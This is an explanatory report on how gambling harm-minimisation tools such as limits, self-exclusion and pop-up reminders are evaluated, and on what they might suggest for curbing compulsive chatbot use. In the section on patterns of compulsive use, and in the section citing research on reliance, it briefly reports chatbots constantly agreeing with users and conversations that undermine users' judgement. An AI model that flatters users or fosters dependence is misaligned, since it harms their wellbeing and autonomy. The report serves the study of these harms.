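# What responsible gambling tools show about curbing compulsive chatbot use

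## How gambling harm-minimisation tools work and how they are tested

Harm-minimisation tools, which operators usually call responsible gambling tools, are features or rules meant to reduce the damage from gambling without banning it. They include on-screen reminders, enforced breaks, limits on money or time, systems that search account records for signs of trouble, and exclusion from gambling altogether. According to *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, a 2022 study of German slots players, 49 of 50 popular gambling sites offered limits or short breaks, and most European regulators require operators to let customers set limits.

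Gambling tools are relevant to AI chatbots because some people use chatbots compulsively, repeatedly failing to cut down use that harms their sleep, work, money or relationships. Few researchers have tested remedies on chatbots directly. Gambling researchers have tested their tools for decades, sometimes on tens of thousands of real customers, and the results vary widely between tools.

### Problem gambling

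Problem gambling is gambling that a person struggles to control and that damages their life or the lives of people close to them. Clinicians diagnose a gambling disorder when someone meets at least four of nine criteria within twelve months. The criteria include repeated failed attempts to stop and "chasing", which means gambling again to win back lost money. Surveys often use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) instead, which has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. A total of 8 or more puts a person in the "problem" band, above the low-risk and moderate-risk bands.

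In a 2025 survey, the addiction research institute ISD Hamburg found that 2.2% of people in Germany aged 18 to 70 had a gambling disorder. In Britain, 4.1% of people who had gambled in the past year scored in the problem gambling range of the Problem Gambling Severity Index, according to *Pilot Randomised Trial of a Brief Online Personalised Feedback Intervention*. *‘Out of sight, out of mind’* cites an estimate that some 440 million people worldwide gamble at some level of risk, including about 72 million with problem gambling or a gambling disorder.

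Lower-risk gamblers each suffer less harm than higher-risk gamblers, but there are so many more of them that their combined harm is greater (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*). Only one in 25 people at moderate risk seeks help, and only one in five of those with gambling problems. A tool inside the gambling product can reach people who never go to a clinic.

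### Deciding calmly, playing in another state

People who gamble too much have often set a spending limit beforehand. *Facilitating Player Control in Gambling* (Parke, Harris and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of people who played video lottery terminals, a kind of networked slot machine. About 80% of both the problem gamblers and the other players reported setting a limit before they began, but 42% of the problem gamblers exceeded theirs, compared with 8% of the others.

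The usual explanation is that players' state of mind changes during play. Excitement narrows their attention, and losses create pressure to win the money back. Some players also slip into dissociation, a trance-like absorption in which they lose track of time and spending. Parke and colleagues describe the remedy as letting people choose a limit in a state of "cold emotions" and then holding them to it, however strong the urge to continue. This is called pre-commitment, and it ranges in length from a daily deposit limit, which caps the money a customer can pay into an account that day, to a five-year self-exclusion.

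Reminders and breaks are meant to interrupt absorption during a session so that the player can think again. Harris and Griffiths (2016), however, in *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*, describe a rival model in which the player feels driven to complete a habit once a cue has triggered it. On that model, an interruption produces craving, and a break on its own could make matters worse.

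Recovery without professional help provides some support for pre-commitment. Between 40% and 82% of people with a gambling disorder recover this way, depending on the study, and setting their own limits, such as taking a fixed sum of cash or leaving their bank cards at home, is among their main techniques. However, these people may have had more control to begin with. Parke and colleagues also argue that a system that asks people with impaired control to choose their own limits may be "fundamentally flawed", because problem gamblers set higher limits.

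### Two questions that sort the tools

The tools differ in whether the user must opt in and whether the user can override them once they apply. These differences distinguish the tools better than their names do.

| | The user can override it | The user cannot override it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The user must opt in** | Soft limit; feedback reports on request | Hard limit; self-exclusion |
| **It applies without opting in** | Dismissible reminder; default limit; unrequested feedback | Enforced break; mandatory limit; imposed exclusion |

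A dismissible reminder is the mildest tool in the table. One common form is the reality check, which the Behavioural Insights Team's *The role of self directed tools and strategies in reducing gambling harm* describes as an alert that leaves the user to decide whether to keep playing. An enforced break stops the product from working for a while after a set amount of use, whether or not the user asked for the break.

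Limits appear in all four cells, which is one reason arguments about whether "limits work" go unresolved. Customers can keep playing after reaching a soft limit but not a hard one. A default limit applies until the customer changes it, while a mandatory limit applies to everyone. In Norway, for example, the state operator caps each customer's losses at 20,000 kroner a month. Many voluntary deposit limits fall between hard and soft because customers can lower them at once but must wait for an increase to take effect, which gives them time to calm down.

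Behavioural tracking can be a weak or a strong measure, depending on what the operator does after detecting a risky pattern. The operator may send an email that the customer deletes, or it may suspend the account.

Self-exclusion looks like the firmest opt-in tool, but it may be quite weak when it covers only one operator, since the person can open an account elsewhere. A multi-operator register, which every licensed operator must check, closes most of that gap. In *Pre-commitment as a strategy for minimizing gambling-related harm*, a submission to the Australian parliament, Williams (2010) argued more generally that a scheme mainly benefits people who have no gambling problem the more it is voluntary, revocable, short, possible to exceed or limited to some machines and sites. He offered this as a reasonable guess from thin evidence.

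### Four levels of evidence

When someone claims that a tool works, they may mean any of four things.

The weakest test of a tool is uptake, or whether people switch it on. *Setting limits on expectations* (Heirene and Wohl, 2025) reports that between 1% and 17% of customers use voluntary tools, based on operators' account data. Among roughly 25,000 customers of two Australian betting sites, 8.5% had an active deposit limit in January 2024. Surveys give higher figures, partly because people who answer surveys use the tools more. Uptake may be low partly because of where operators put the tools. *Acceptability and Perceived Usefulness of a Digital Gambling Harm Minimization Tool* notes that they are often under headings such as "help" or "gambling problems", which leads customers to conclude that the tools are for somebody else.

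Heirene and Wohl warn that "uptake is not synonymous with meaningful use". They make a partial exception for limits, because a customer who sets one has at least decided to restrict their gambling, whereas a customer can sign up for account statements and never open them.

Adherence, which means staying under the limit or staying away during the exclusion, is stronger evidence. But someone can adhere perfectly to a limit that is too high to restrict their gambling.

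A fall in total gambling across all providers is stronger evidence still. The usual measure is net loss, the money staked minus the money won back. Many studies instead use theoretical loss, the amount bet multiplied by the house edge. A customer who stakes €1,000 on games with a 5% house edge has a theoretical loss of €50, whatever the actual result. Either figure normally comes from one operator's records, which is a serious weakness. Harris and Griffiths observe that the most troubled gamblers tend to use several platforms at once, so a customer who hits a limit on one site may move to another. Researchers call this displacement, and they cannot detect it from one company's data.

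The strongest evidence that a tool works is a fall in harm. *Effects of interventional public health laws and regulations* (Fisher, Piper and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of seven kinds of harm: financial, relational, psychological, physical, work-related or educational, cultural, and criminal. Spending is only an indirect measure of these, because a monthly loss that one household barely notices can leave another unable to pay its rent. Repeated scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) measure harm more directly, though they rely on people's own reports.

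A tool is cosmetic if researchers test it properly and find that offering it to people, or even having them use it, does not change total gambling or harm. Such a tool can still attract users. In a Finnish trial, prompts led more customers to set deposit limits but did not reduce their gambling. Nobody yet knows whether an untested tool is cosmetic.

### Who chose the tool

The most common way to overrate a tool is to compare people who use it with people who do not. Any difference may come from who chose to use the tool rather than from the tool itself, which is called the selection effect.

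*Innovation, transition, change* (Wheaton, Collard and Nairn, 2024) describes a study by Auer and colleagues of 49,560 customers of a European operator, of whom 649, or 1.31%, set a deposit limit for the first time in early 2017. Among the heaviest gamblers who set a limit, the median wager fell by about 64%, from €22,179 in the first quarter of 2017 to €8,042 in the same quarter of 2018. Among similarly heavy gamblers who set no limit, it fell by half, from €21,963 to €10,986. An operator that advertised only the 64% drop could therefore overstate the effect of setting a limit.

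So most of the drop would probably have happened anyway. Wheaton and colleagues note that the original study does not explain the large fall in both groups. Regression to the mean is a likely reason, because people picked out at an extreme tend to be less extreme later, whatever anyone does. The remaining gap of about 14 percentage points may be the effect of the limit, but it may also reflect that people who set limits had already decided to cut down.

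The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Riley and colleagues conclude that people who opt in to feedback tools are mostly low-risk gamblers already playing safely, which would leave a tool little to improve. Yet they also cite a survey in which people at risk were the main users of online tools. Wheaton and colleagues describe a Canadian survey of 10,054 regular gamblers in which those who set limits had higher PGSI scores than those who did not. Adjusting for age and past spending reduces some of this bias, but researchers cannot adjust for a gambler's private decision to stop.

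A randomised trial deals with the selection effect by letting chance decide who gets the tool. It can reliably measure the effect of offering the tool, but only for the customers and site studied, over the trial period. Some trials randomise a prompt to set a limit but leave the choice of limit to the customer. If one customer in a hundred responds, even a strong effect on that customer disappears in the group average, and comparing only the responders with everyone else brings back the selection effect. Most trials also use data from a single operator, so they miss gambling elsewhere.

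A before-and-after study of a rule change measures how gambling changes across a whole population. The rule applies to everyone, so nobody selects themselves into it, and a survey can pick up gambling wherever it takes place. Hansen and Rossow, whose work Harris and Griffiths review, used questionnaires from about 60,000 adolescents to study Norway's ban on banknotes in slot machines. After the ban, the frequency of slot-machine gambling fell by 20%, overall gambling fell by 10%, and the proportion of problem gamblers fell by 20%. If the teenagers had merely switched games, overall gambling should have held steady. However, this design can't separate the ban's effect from that of anything else that changed in Norway at the time.

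When a test of single machines finds no such effect, it is not always clear whether the test missed one or there was none to find. An Australian study of 779 gamblers found no difference in any aspect of play between machines that refused notes above $20 and ordinary machines. This does not contradict the finding about a ban, because a $20 limit is a much weaker measure.

### What the broad reviews conclude

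Three recent reviews cover much of this research. Riley and colleagues examined 55 studies from January 2015 to July 2022, conducted in venues, online and in laboratories. *Update 2025*, by ISD and the University of Bremen, covers only online gambling in real conditions and includes 42 publications on 48 measures. The largest review, by Wheaton and colleagues at the University of Bristol, covers 142 academic papers and 15 other reports, but it is a scoping review, which maps a field without grading the quality of each study.

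The quality of these studies is a fair concern. An earlier review by Ladouceur and colleagues, summarised in *Analyzing Consumer Protection for Gamblers Across Different Online Gambling Operators*, found only six of 29 real-world studies rigorous enough to interpret with confidence. Quality has improved modestly since then. ISD rated the risk of bias as low in ten of its 42 publications, moderate in 25 and high in seven. Riley and colleagues judged the studies they reviewed to be generally well conducted, but found that many did not account for confounders, meaning other differences between the groups that could explain the result.

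Researchers disagree most sharply about limits. For limits and self-exclusion, Wheaton and colleagues found "limited evidence that either of these tools worked". *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a 2021 review, similarly concluded that neither reliably reduces time or money spent. Riley and colleagues saw potential benefits for some gamblers but very low uptake. Heirene and Wohl, who both disclose funding with industry links, call the evidence for limits robust.

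At least two of the five studies that Heirene and Wohl cite are also in the Bristol review, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from reading different research. Those two studies measured wagers or theoretical loss at one operator. The evidence is fairly good if lower spending on one site counts as success. Wheaton and colleagues wanted evidence about harm and spending elsewhere, which the studies barely provide. Their stricter standard seems right for judging whether a tool protects people.

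ISD considers limits suitable in principle for countering addiction risks but recommends that they be binding, so it is not endorsing opt-in limits. It also calls for a central exclusion system covering every form of online gambling. Wheaton and colleagues found no evaluations of industry-wide exclusion schemes such as Britain's Gamstop, and Riley and colleagues found that breaches of exclusion were common and that staff often overlooked them.

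Riley and colleagues called the evidence on pop-up messages "mixed and inconclusive", while ISD found slight positive effects. Riley and colleagues also thought longer enforced breaks might work better than short ones. This is compatible with Wheaton and colleagues' finding that deposits fell in the short term after enforced breaks, with no lasting change in behaviour. All three groups of reviewers rated personalised feedback, which tells customers about their own gambling, above generic warnings.

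Some of their recommendations go further than their evidence. Riley and colleagues want more attention to opt-out and mandatory tools, which they compare to seatbelts because the law requires those of every driver, not only dangerous ones. But they add that the effectiveness of such limits needs more study. Wheaton and colleagues suggest that changing the products themselves could do more than any of these tools. Most of the research behind that suggestion comes from laboratories, which is further from real harm than the operator data they found inadequate. In July 2026, the German team judged online player protection still insufficient in the heading of its announcement, the University of Bremen's *Online Gambling* (2026).

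## Compulsive chatbot use and how it differs from problem gambling

Compulsive use occurs with both companion chatbots and general assistants. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, offer a continuing relationship with a persona, often a friend or romantic partner. General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle tasks and questions, but many people also use them for company. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, 27% of American adults who use the internet reported social interactions with general assistants or similar systems.

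### Definitions and questionnaires

The two main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5-TR and the ICD-11, include gambling disorder but no disorder of chatbot use, so many researchers write of "problematic use". *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines this as a pattern of use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) suggests four tentative signs: failed attempts to cut down, damage to study, work or social life, reliance on the chatbot to manage moods, and continued use despite knowing the harm. Failed attempts to cut down are also a criterion for gambling disorder, but the list has no counterpart to another criterion, chasing losses.

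Vasiliu counts at least seven questionnaires. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, has 11 statements about things such as preoccupation with ChatGPT, lost sleep, hiding use from others and turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety. Its developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found that those with higher scores tended to be more depressed. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, wrote a scale with one item for each of the nine criteria for internet gaming disorder.

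Questionnaires about compulsive chatbot use don't all measure the same thing. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers used the same few terms for compulsive use, delegating thinking to AI, and emotional dependence. One questionnaire includes both "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", so a contented user with a strong bond and a miserable one who cannot stop could get similar scores. Another study borrowed items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

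Most of the scales use criteria from research on other addictions. Dagnino and colleagues object that such scales are built on the assumption that chatbot problems have the same structure as gambling or gaming problems, so they can't be used to test that assumption.

### How common it is

Estimates of how common compulsive chatbot use is range from a fraction of one percent to about a third. The lowest is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which covers possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT within a single week. The highest come from surveys of students and teenagers.

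| People studied | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users (OpenAI) | Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| 1,426 people in China and the US (Sun and colleagues) | Problematic use, from patterns of symptoms | 5–10% |
| 5,057 Chinese adolescents (cited by Vasiliu) | AI dependence | 17.1% |
| 3,843 adolescents in the same project, a semester later | AI dependence | 24.2% |
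| 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe (cited by Vasiliu) | Addictive patterns of use | 32.7% |

OpenAI's percentage is tiny, but it represents about 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users at the time reported in Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). The estimate is also sensitive to small detection errors. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If such a system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.1%. On the other hand, it would miss people who use ChatGPT compulsively without expressing attachment to it.

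The student figures are probably too high to apply to the general population. They imply that chatbot dependence is eight to fifteen times as common in these groups as gambling disorder is among German adults. Lenient questionnaires are a likelier explanation than a real difference of that size. The Chinese project used five items adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. Its second survey covered about a quarter fewer adolescents than its first, so part of the apparent rise may reflect who stayed in the study.

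Attachment to chatbots is much more common than compulsive use is in any of these estimates. Among the social users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. That is roughly one in ten of all American adults online. Fewer said they would miss personal conversations with AI "a lot" (24%) or would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family (11%). A person can give any of these answers without having tried and failed to cut down.

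### The dispute over the word "addiction"

In a 2025 paper on the "ChatGPT addiction" construct, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argued that researchers have not yet shown that chatbot use involves the impaired control, distress and real damage to a person's life that distinguish an addiction from a habit. They warned that using the word "addiction" loosely may trivialise serious addictions. They also argued that some existing scales find addiction because they are built on the assumption that AI use leads to it.

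*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion. They judged the studies against strict definitions. To count as attached, for instance, a person must want to stay close to the attachment figure, turn to it in distress, rely on it as a base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it, so fondness or frequent use isn't enough. The 12 studies did not show either attachment in this sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review isn't exhaustive, and some of its studies concern physical robots.

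Others think an addiction framework is already useful. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose one partly because intensive chatbot use may destabilise some vulnerable people, in rare cases with psychotic symptoms. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, accept that over-diagnosis is a danger but argue that missing real problems is also harmful. *When the market asks no price* cites experimental work by Kirk and colleagues in which 23.4% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern addiction researchers have long associated with drug use.

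Sun and colleagues take a middle position. They found that symptoms of problematic AI use clustered much like those of gaming disorder, and most resembled the symptoms of players who use games to escape anxiety or depression. They still prefer the term "problematic use" to "addiction". Some of the resemblance is expected because they built their scale from the gaming criteria.

The critics seem right that the evidence doesn't support a new diagnosis. But a person who wants to cut down and can't may benefit from a limit even without one. Diagnosis matters more for compulsory limits, because a regulator needs stronger evidence of harm to restrict everyone's use than a company needs to offer an optional setting.

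### Does more time make people worse off?

The most detailed experiment so far comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format and topic. The formats were text, a neutral voice, and a more expressive "engaging" voice. Participants either chose their own topics or were given personal ones, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal ones, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

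Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less with other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores, age and gender. All four links were statistically significant. The largest regression coefficient was 0.10, for emotional dependence, compared with −0.05 for socialising, 0.04 for problematic use and 0.03 for loneliness.

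However, participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time, so the links may run in either direction. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for this.

The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot. Averaged over all conditions, loneliness and socialising fell slightly, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could account for this. The study therefore can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than not using it. Few participants were heavy users. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

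Participants were randomly assigned a format and a topic, and the format affected how long they talked. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Yet among people with equal daily use, both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group. This advantage faded among heavier users, and heavy users of the neutral voice had more problematic use than heavy users of text. The comparisons at equal use are less reliable than they look, because the voices led people to talk for longer and matching people on time therefore partly undoes the randomisation.

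The results by conversation topic complicate the case for regulating only companion products. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less dependence and less problematic use. Impersonal conversations, which are typical of general assistants, were associated with more dependence among people who talked for longer. However, dependence and problematic use at the end of the study were higher among participants who had used companion chatbots before it began.

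Suh and colleagues looked at why people used chatbots as well as how much. They followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. In that experiment, one group spent at least ten minutes a day on social and emotional conversations with an assigned chatbot, while a comparison group used AI as they normally would. Neither group became measurably more dependent over the five weeks.

People who reported stronger motives of any kind for using AI had higher scores for problematic use a year later. Whether they were by then using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties explained this better than how often they used it, even among people whose original motive was practical. Of the personal characteristics the researchers examined, including loneliness and impulsivity, only age had a reliable link with problematic use.

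This suggests that counting hours alone would pick out the wrong people, but the study is small, and participants reported their current purposes and their problems in the same survey, so some may have been using AI compulsively before they turned to it for comfort. The researchers also left out the questionnaire's item on failed attempts to cut down because it overlapped with another scale in the survey, so their main score lacks the most direct sign of compulsion.

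### Three patterns of compulsive use

Shen and colleagues searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, and kept 334 entries in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms. Among those 197 entries, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts, 32% described conflict with other parts of life, 23% described relapse after trying to stop, and 19% described distress when the person could not use the chatbot.

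The researchers sorted the cases into three types, leaving 110 entries whose type they could not identify.

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 cases): the user becomes absorbed in fictional worlds and characters, and may come to prefer them to ordinary life. Many of these users already had a habit of excessive daydreaming.
- **Pseudosocial companion** (86 cases): the user becomes attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend, partner or therapist. Loneliness was a common background.
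- **Epistemic rabbit hole** (13 cases): the user compulsively asks open-ended questions, often in the belief that this is productive, at the expense of other responsibilities.

According to Shen and colleagues, the common attraction is that users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. Product design adds to this, for example by having chatbots constantly agree with users and letting users run many chats at once. Sexual content appeared in 23 posts, but the researchers did not make it a separate type because it was not closely tied to any one pattern.

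Few people described needing more and more hours to get the same satisfaction, which is how addiction researchers usually define tolerance. Instead, they opened more conversations or began using the chatbot for emotional support as well as information. A system that checked only for rising hours could miss these changes.

In 79 entries, people rated a recovery method they had tried. The most common method was to stop or cut down, often by deleting the app or the account. Thirteen people found this helpful and 15 did not. Some repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app.

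Replacing the chatbot seemed to work better. Among escapist roleplayers, 18 of 19 entries described alternative outlets or hobbies as helpful, including writing stories, drawing, and roleplaying with other people. Seeking out real relationships helped all four of the pseudosocial users who tried it but none of the three roleplayers. This difference is plausible, since someone who misses a fictional world may not want company, but seven people are far too few to establish it.

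The study can't show how common any of the types is. People who post about addiction on Reddit are an unusual group, and roleplayers may be more likely to post there. The researchers also excluded deleted accounts, which may have removed some people who had successfully quit the internet. The recovery accounts are still useful as a source of ideas, and they suggest that a tool that only blocks access will often leave the user's original need unmet.

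### Money lost and hours spent

Money lost is a natural, if rough, measure of gambling harm, because operators record each customer's losses and losing money is never a benefit in itself. Time spent with a chatbot is harder to interpret. Three hours could be an afternoon's work, comfort after a bereavement, or the reason someone missed a night's sleep. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial on attachment to AI, similarly argues that a meaningful bond can support a person's life, and that it becomes a concern when the person repeatedly struggles to adapt it and suffers as a result.

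Gamblers can check their balance to see their losses, but chatbot users' own ratings are not a reliable sign of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that signs of reliance and dependency were associated with more exchanges that could undermine a user's judgement. The Decoder's *Daddy, Master, Guru*, which describes this analysis of 1.5 million conversations, reports that the people affected at first rated the conversations positively.

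Deposit limits have no direct equivalent for chatbots. Many chatbots are free or charge a flat monthly fee, so a spending cap would rarely stop anyone. A cap on hours would restrict programmers who use chatbots for work as well as compulsive users. It would probably work better if it applied only to certain kinds of use, such as roleplay after midnight, or if users set the number of hours themselves.

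Without a measure like money lost, tools for curbing chatbot use are also harder to test. In a gambling trial, researchers can treat lower net losses as a rough sign of success. In a chatbot trial, a drop in hours might mean that people were sleeping better or that they had lost something useful. Researchers would also have to ask about sleep, work, relationships and failed attempts to cut down.

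### Unpredictable wins and attentive replies

Gambling products pay out unpredictably, and losses give players a reason to continue that chatbot users don't have, since they have nothing to win back. Vasiliu contrasts gambling's hold on players with that of chatbots, which keep people's attention through immediate, personal replies that seem to come from someone who understands.

Chatbot replies vary too, so the contrast with gambling isn't absolute. In a 2025 literature review that Vasiliu summarises, Shen and Yoon suggested that an almost satisfactory answer may act like a near miss on a slot machine and tempt the user to try again. They inferred this from research on other rewards, so it remains a hypothesis about chatbots.

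If responsiveness and attachment are the main attraction, enforced breaks will carry over only partly from gambling to chatbot use. A break gives a gambler's excitement time to fade, but a lonely person is still lonely when it ends, and the break may come when they most want company. Pairing breaks with another source of company or outlet would fit the Reddit accounts better. Breaks may suit the epistemic rabbit hole better, since someone absorbed in a chain of questions may need only a stopping point.

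Factual reminders may also be less effective than they seem. One person in Shen and colleagues' study knew the relationship was not real but was too used to it to stop.

### Verified customers and anonymous accounts

Licensed online gambling operators generally verify their customers' identities, so a limit or an exclusion can follow a person from one account to another. Most chatbot companies ask for little more than an email address or a phone number. OpenAI has introduced an age prediction system to identify children, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), but estimating a person's age does not establish who they are.

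Without verified identities, a user can escape a mandatory limit by opening another account, and operators that share a register cannot reliably recognise the people on it. Users could also easily switch to another chatbot. Nearly half (47%) of the social users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey already used two or more bots or personalities regularly. Tools that users choose are less vulnerable to these workarounds, at least while the user still wants them to work.

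Companies could verify every user's identity, but this would intrude on privacy more than it does in gambling. A chatbot record may contain a person's secrets, while a betting record shows stakes and losses. In the same survey, 39% of the social users said they occasionally told AI things they would not tell other people. Linking those conversations to a legal name might deter some of the people who most need help.

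Chatbot logs could make behavioural tracking more informative than it is in gambling. Suh and colleagues note that companies can infer from these logs both how often people use a chatbot and what they use it for. A betting company has no comparable evidence of why a customer is playing. But a chatbot company would have to analyse intimate conversations to get such evidence, and some users would regard that as a harm in itself.

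### Giving up a pastime and giving up a tool

Most people can stop gambling without losing anything they need. Someone who gives up a general assistant may lose a tool they rely on for work or study, and someone who gives up a companion chatbot may grieve for it. Chatbot users therefore have more to lose from full self-exclusion than gamblers do, and fewer of them are likely to accept it.

Partial exclusion is possible, however, because a company or a user can change what a chatbot does without removing it. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modelled on his idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. In agreement with his psychiatrist, he replaced the lovers with two figures who resembled caring sisters, and he ruled out romantic themes. His condition gradually improved over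 the next ten days. This is a single case with a short follow-up, and the man had professional support and was willing to keep to the new rules.

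## Reminders the user can dismiss

Dismissible reminders leave the product unchanged, so any benefit depends on the user's resolve at a moment when it may be weakest. But they cost little to provide, barely inconvenience people who don't need them, and reach people who would never look for a tool themselves.

### How a pop-up is meant to work

A pop-up covers the game until the player responds, which should break the player's absorption and give them a moment to think. Galipeau, Jacques and colleagues (2025) explain this reasoning in their plan for a new trial, *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions*. They think pop-ups best suit gamblers who have not yet noticed a problem, because these gamblers are the least likely to look for protection themselves.

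The wording of a reminder can add to the effect of the interruption. An informative message gives a fact, often to correct a false belief, such as that a player can influence a slot machine. A self-appraisal message prompts players to judge their own behaviour. A normative message compares them with other players. A personalised-spending message shows them how much they have spent or how close they are to a limit they set. Many pop-ups combine several types.

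The gambling examples below come from Galipeau and colleagues. The chatbot versions are invented, to show what each type might look like there.

| Type of message | In gambling | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | "The way you play will not increase your chances of winning" | This character is software and has no feelings |
| Self-appraisal | "Have you spent more than you can afford?" | Have you stayed up later than you meant to? |
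| Normative | "Only a few people play more than 1000 slot games" | Few people chat for this long in one day |
| Personalised spending | "You have reached your preset limit of 20 credits" | You have spent nine hours here this week |

Players notice pop-ups. Harris and Griffiths describe an experiment in which 92 students saw either fixed signs or pop-ups on electronic gambling machines. Afterwards, 83% of the pop-up group could recall the message unprompted, compared with 15.6% of the fixed-sign group.

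Messages can also change beliefs without changing behavior, since a player may accept that the machine is random and still want to keep playing. In another experiment that Harris and Griffiths describe, 40 students saw either messages correcting mistaken ideas about the game or plain pauses. The messages reduced mistaken thinking more than the pauses did, but neither changed how the students gambled.

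### The meta-analysis of 18 studies

The most favourable evidence comes from *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 18 studies. The estimated average effect on behaviour, such as the number of bets or the amount staked, was g = 0.505 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.746). The effect on cognition, which included false beliefs and awareness of time and money, was g = 0.413.

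Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. If people who see no message place 100 bets on average, with a standard deviation of 40, a g of 0.5 means that people who see the message place about 80. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

That average is a poor guide to what happens on a real gambling site. Fourteen of the 18 studies took place entirely in laboratories, and seven used university students. Laboratory participants usually bet virtual credits or money from the researchers, so they can't lose money they need. Galipeau and colleagues add that participants may gamble less because they guess that the researchers want them to. In their own trial, 80 people gamble in a replica bar, believing that the money at risk is theirs and that the study is about how realistic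 the session feels.

Field tests are scarce partly because researchers need an operator's cooperation. Galipeau and colleagues describe a venue study in which an owner asked the researchers to show their message for 10 seconds once an hour instead of 15 seconds four times an hour.

The studies were also short. Only two followed participants after the session, one for a week and the other for two. People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, so a warning probably has less effect the fiftieth time than the first.

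Some of the large effects result from how effect sizes are calculated. One field study counted online slot sessions that ended at exactly 1,000 games, before and after the operator introduced a pop-up at that point. The number rose from 5 of 4,220 sessions to 45 of 4,205. The meta-analysis counts this as an effect above 1.00, which is very large by the usual convention. The odds ratio is about 9, and a standard conversion, which divides its natural logarithm by 1.81, gives an effect of about 1.2. The conversion uses only the ratio between the groups, so the effect can be very large even though roughly 99% of players carried on.

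This weakens one of the meta-analysis's more reassuring findings, that effects were no smaller in real settings than in laboratories. The comparison included only four real-world results, and similar effect sizes (g) can correspond to very different amounts of change.

Results also varied across the 18 studies, and about 82% of the variation in the behavioural results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The five results above 1.00 all came from messages that seemed personalised to the player's gambling, such as a notice that the player had reached a limit. Studies that found no effect tended to use generic statements about how the game works.

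### Stopping after 1,000 games

*Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examined whether better wording would get more people at the same site to stop playing. The original pop-up told customers that they had played 1,000 slot games, which takes about an hour, and asked whether they wanted to continue. In September 2013 the operator replaced it with a longer message, which added that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning does not rise during a session, and that taking a break often helps.

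The researchers compared 800,000 sessions from the three months before the change with 800,000 from the three months after. Together with the earlier study, this gives four results:

| Message at 1,000 games | Sessions that reached 1,000 games | Ended at that point | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier study) | 4,220 | 5 | 0.12% |
| Simple (earlier study) | 4,205 | 45 | 1.07% |
| Simple (2013) | 11,232 | 75 | 0.67% |
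| Longer (2013) | 11,878 | 169 | 1.42% |

The paper reports the last figure as 1.39%, but its own counts give 1.42%. Either way, the longer message doubled the share of players who stopped, but more than 98% kept playing. Few sessions reach 1,000 games, so the message ended about two of every 10,000 sessions on the site.

The change of wording may not explain all of the doubling. The same simple message ended 1.07% of long sessions in one period and 0.67% in another, so the response varies even with identical wording. The operator did not randomise the messages, and the new one was longer and had different content.

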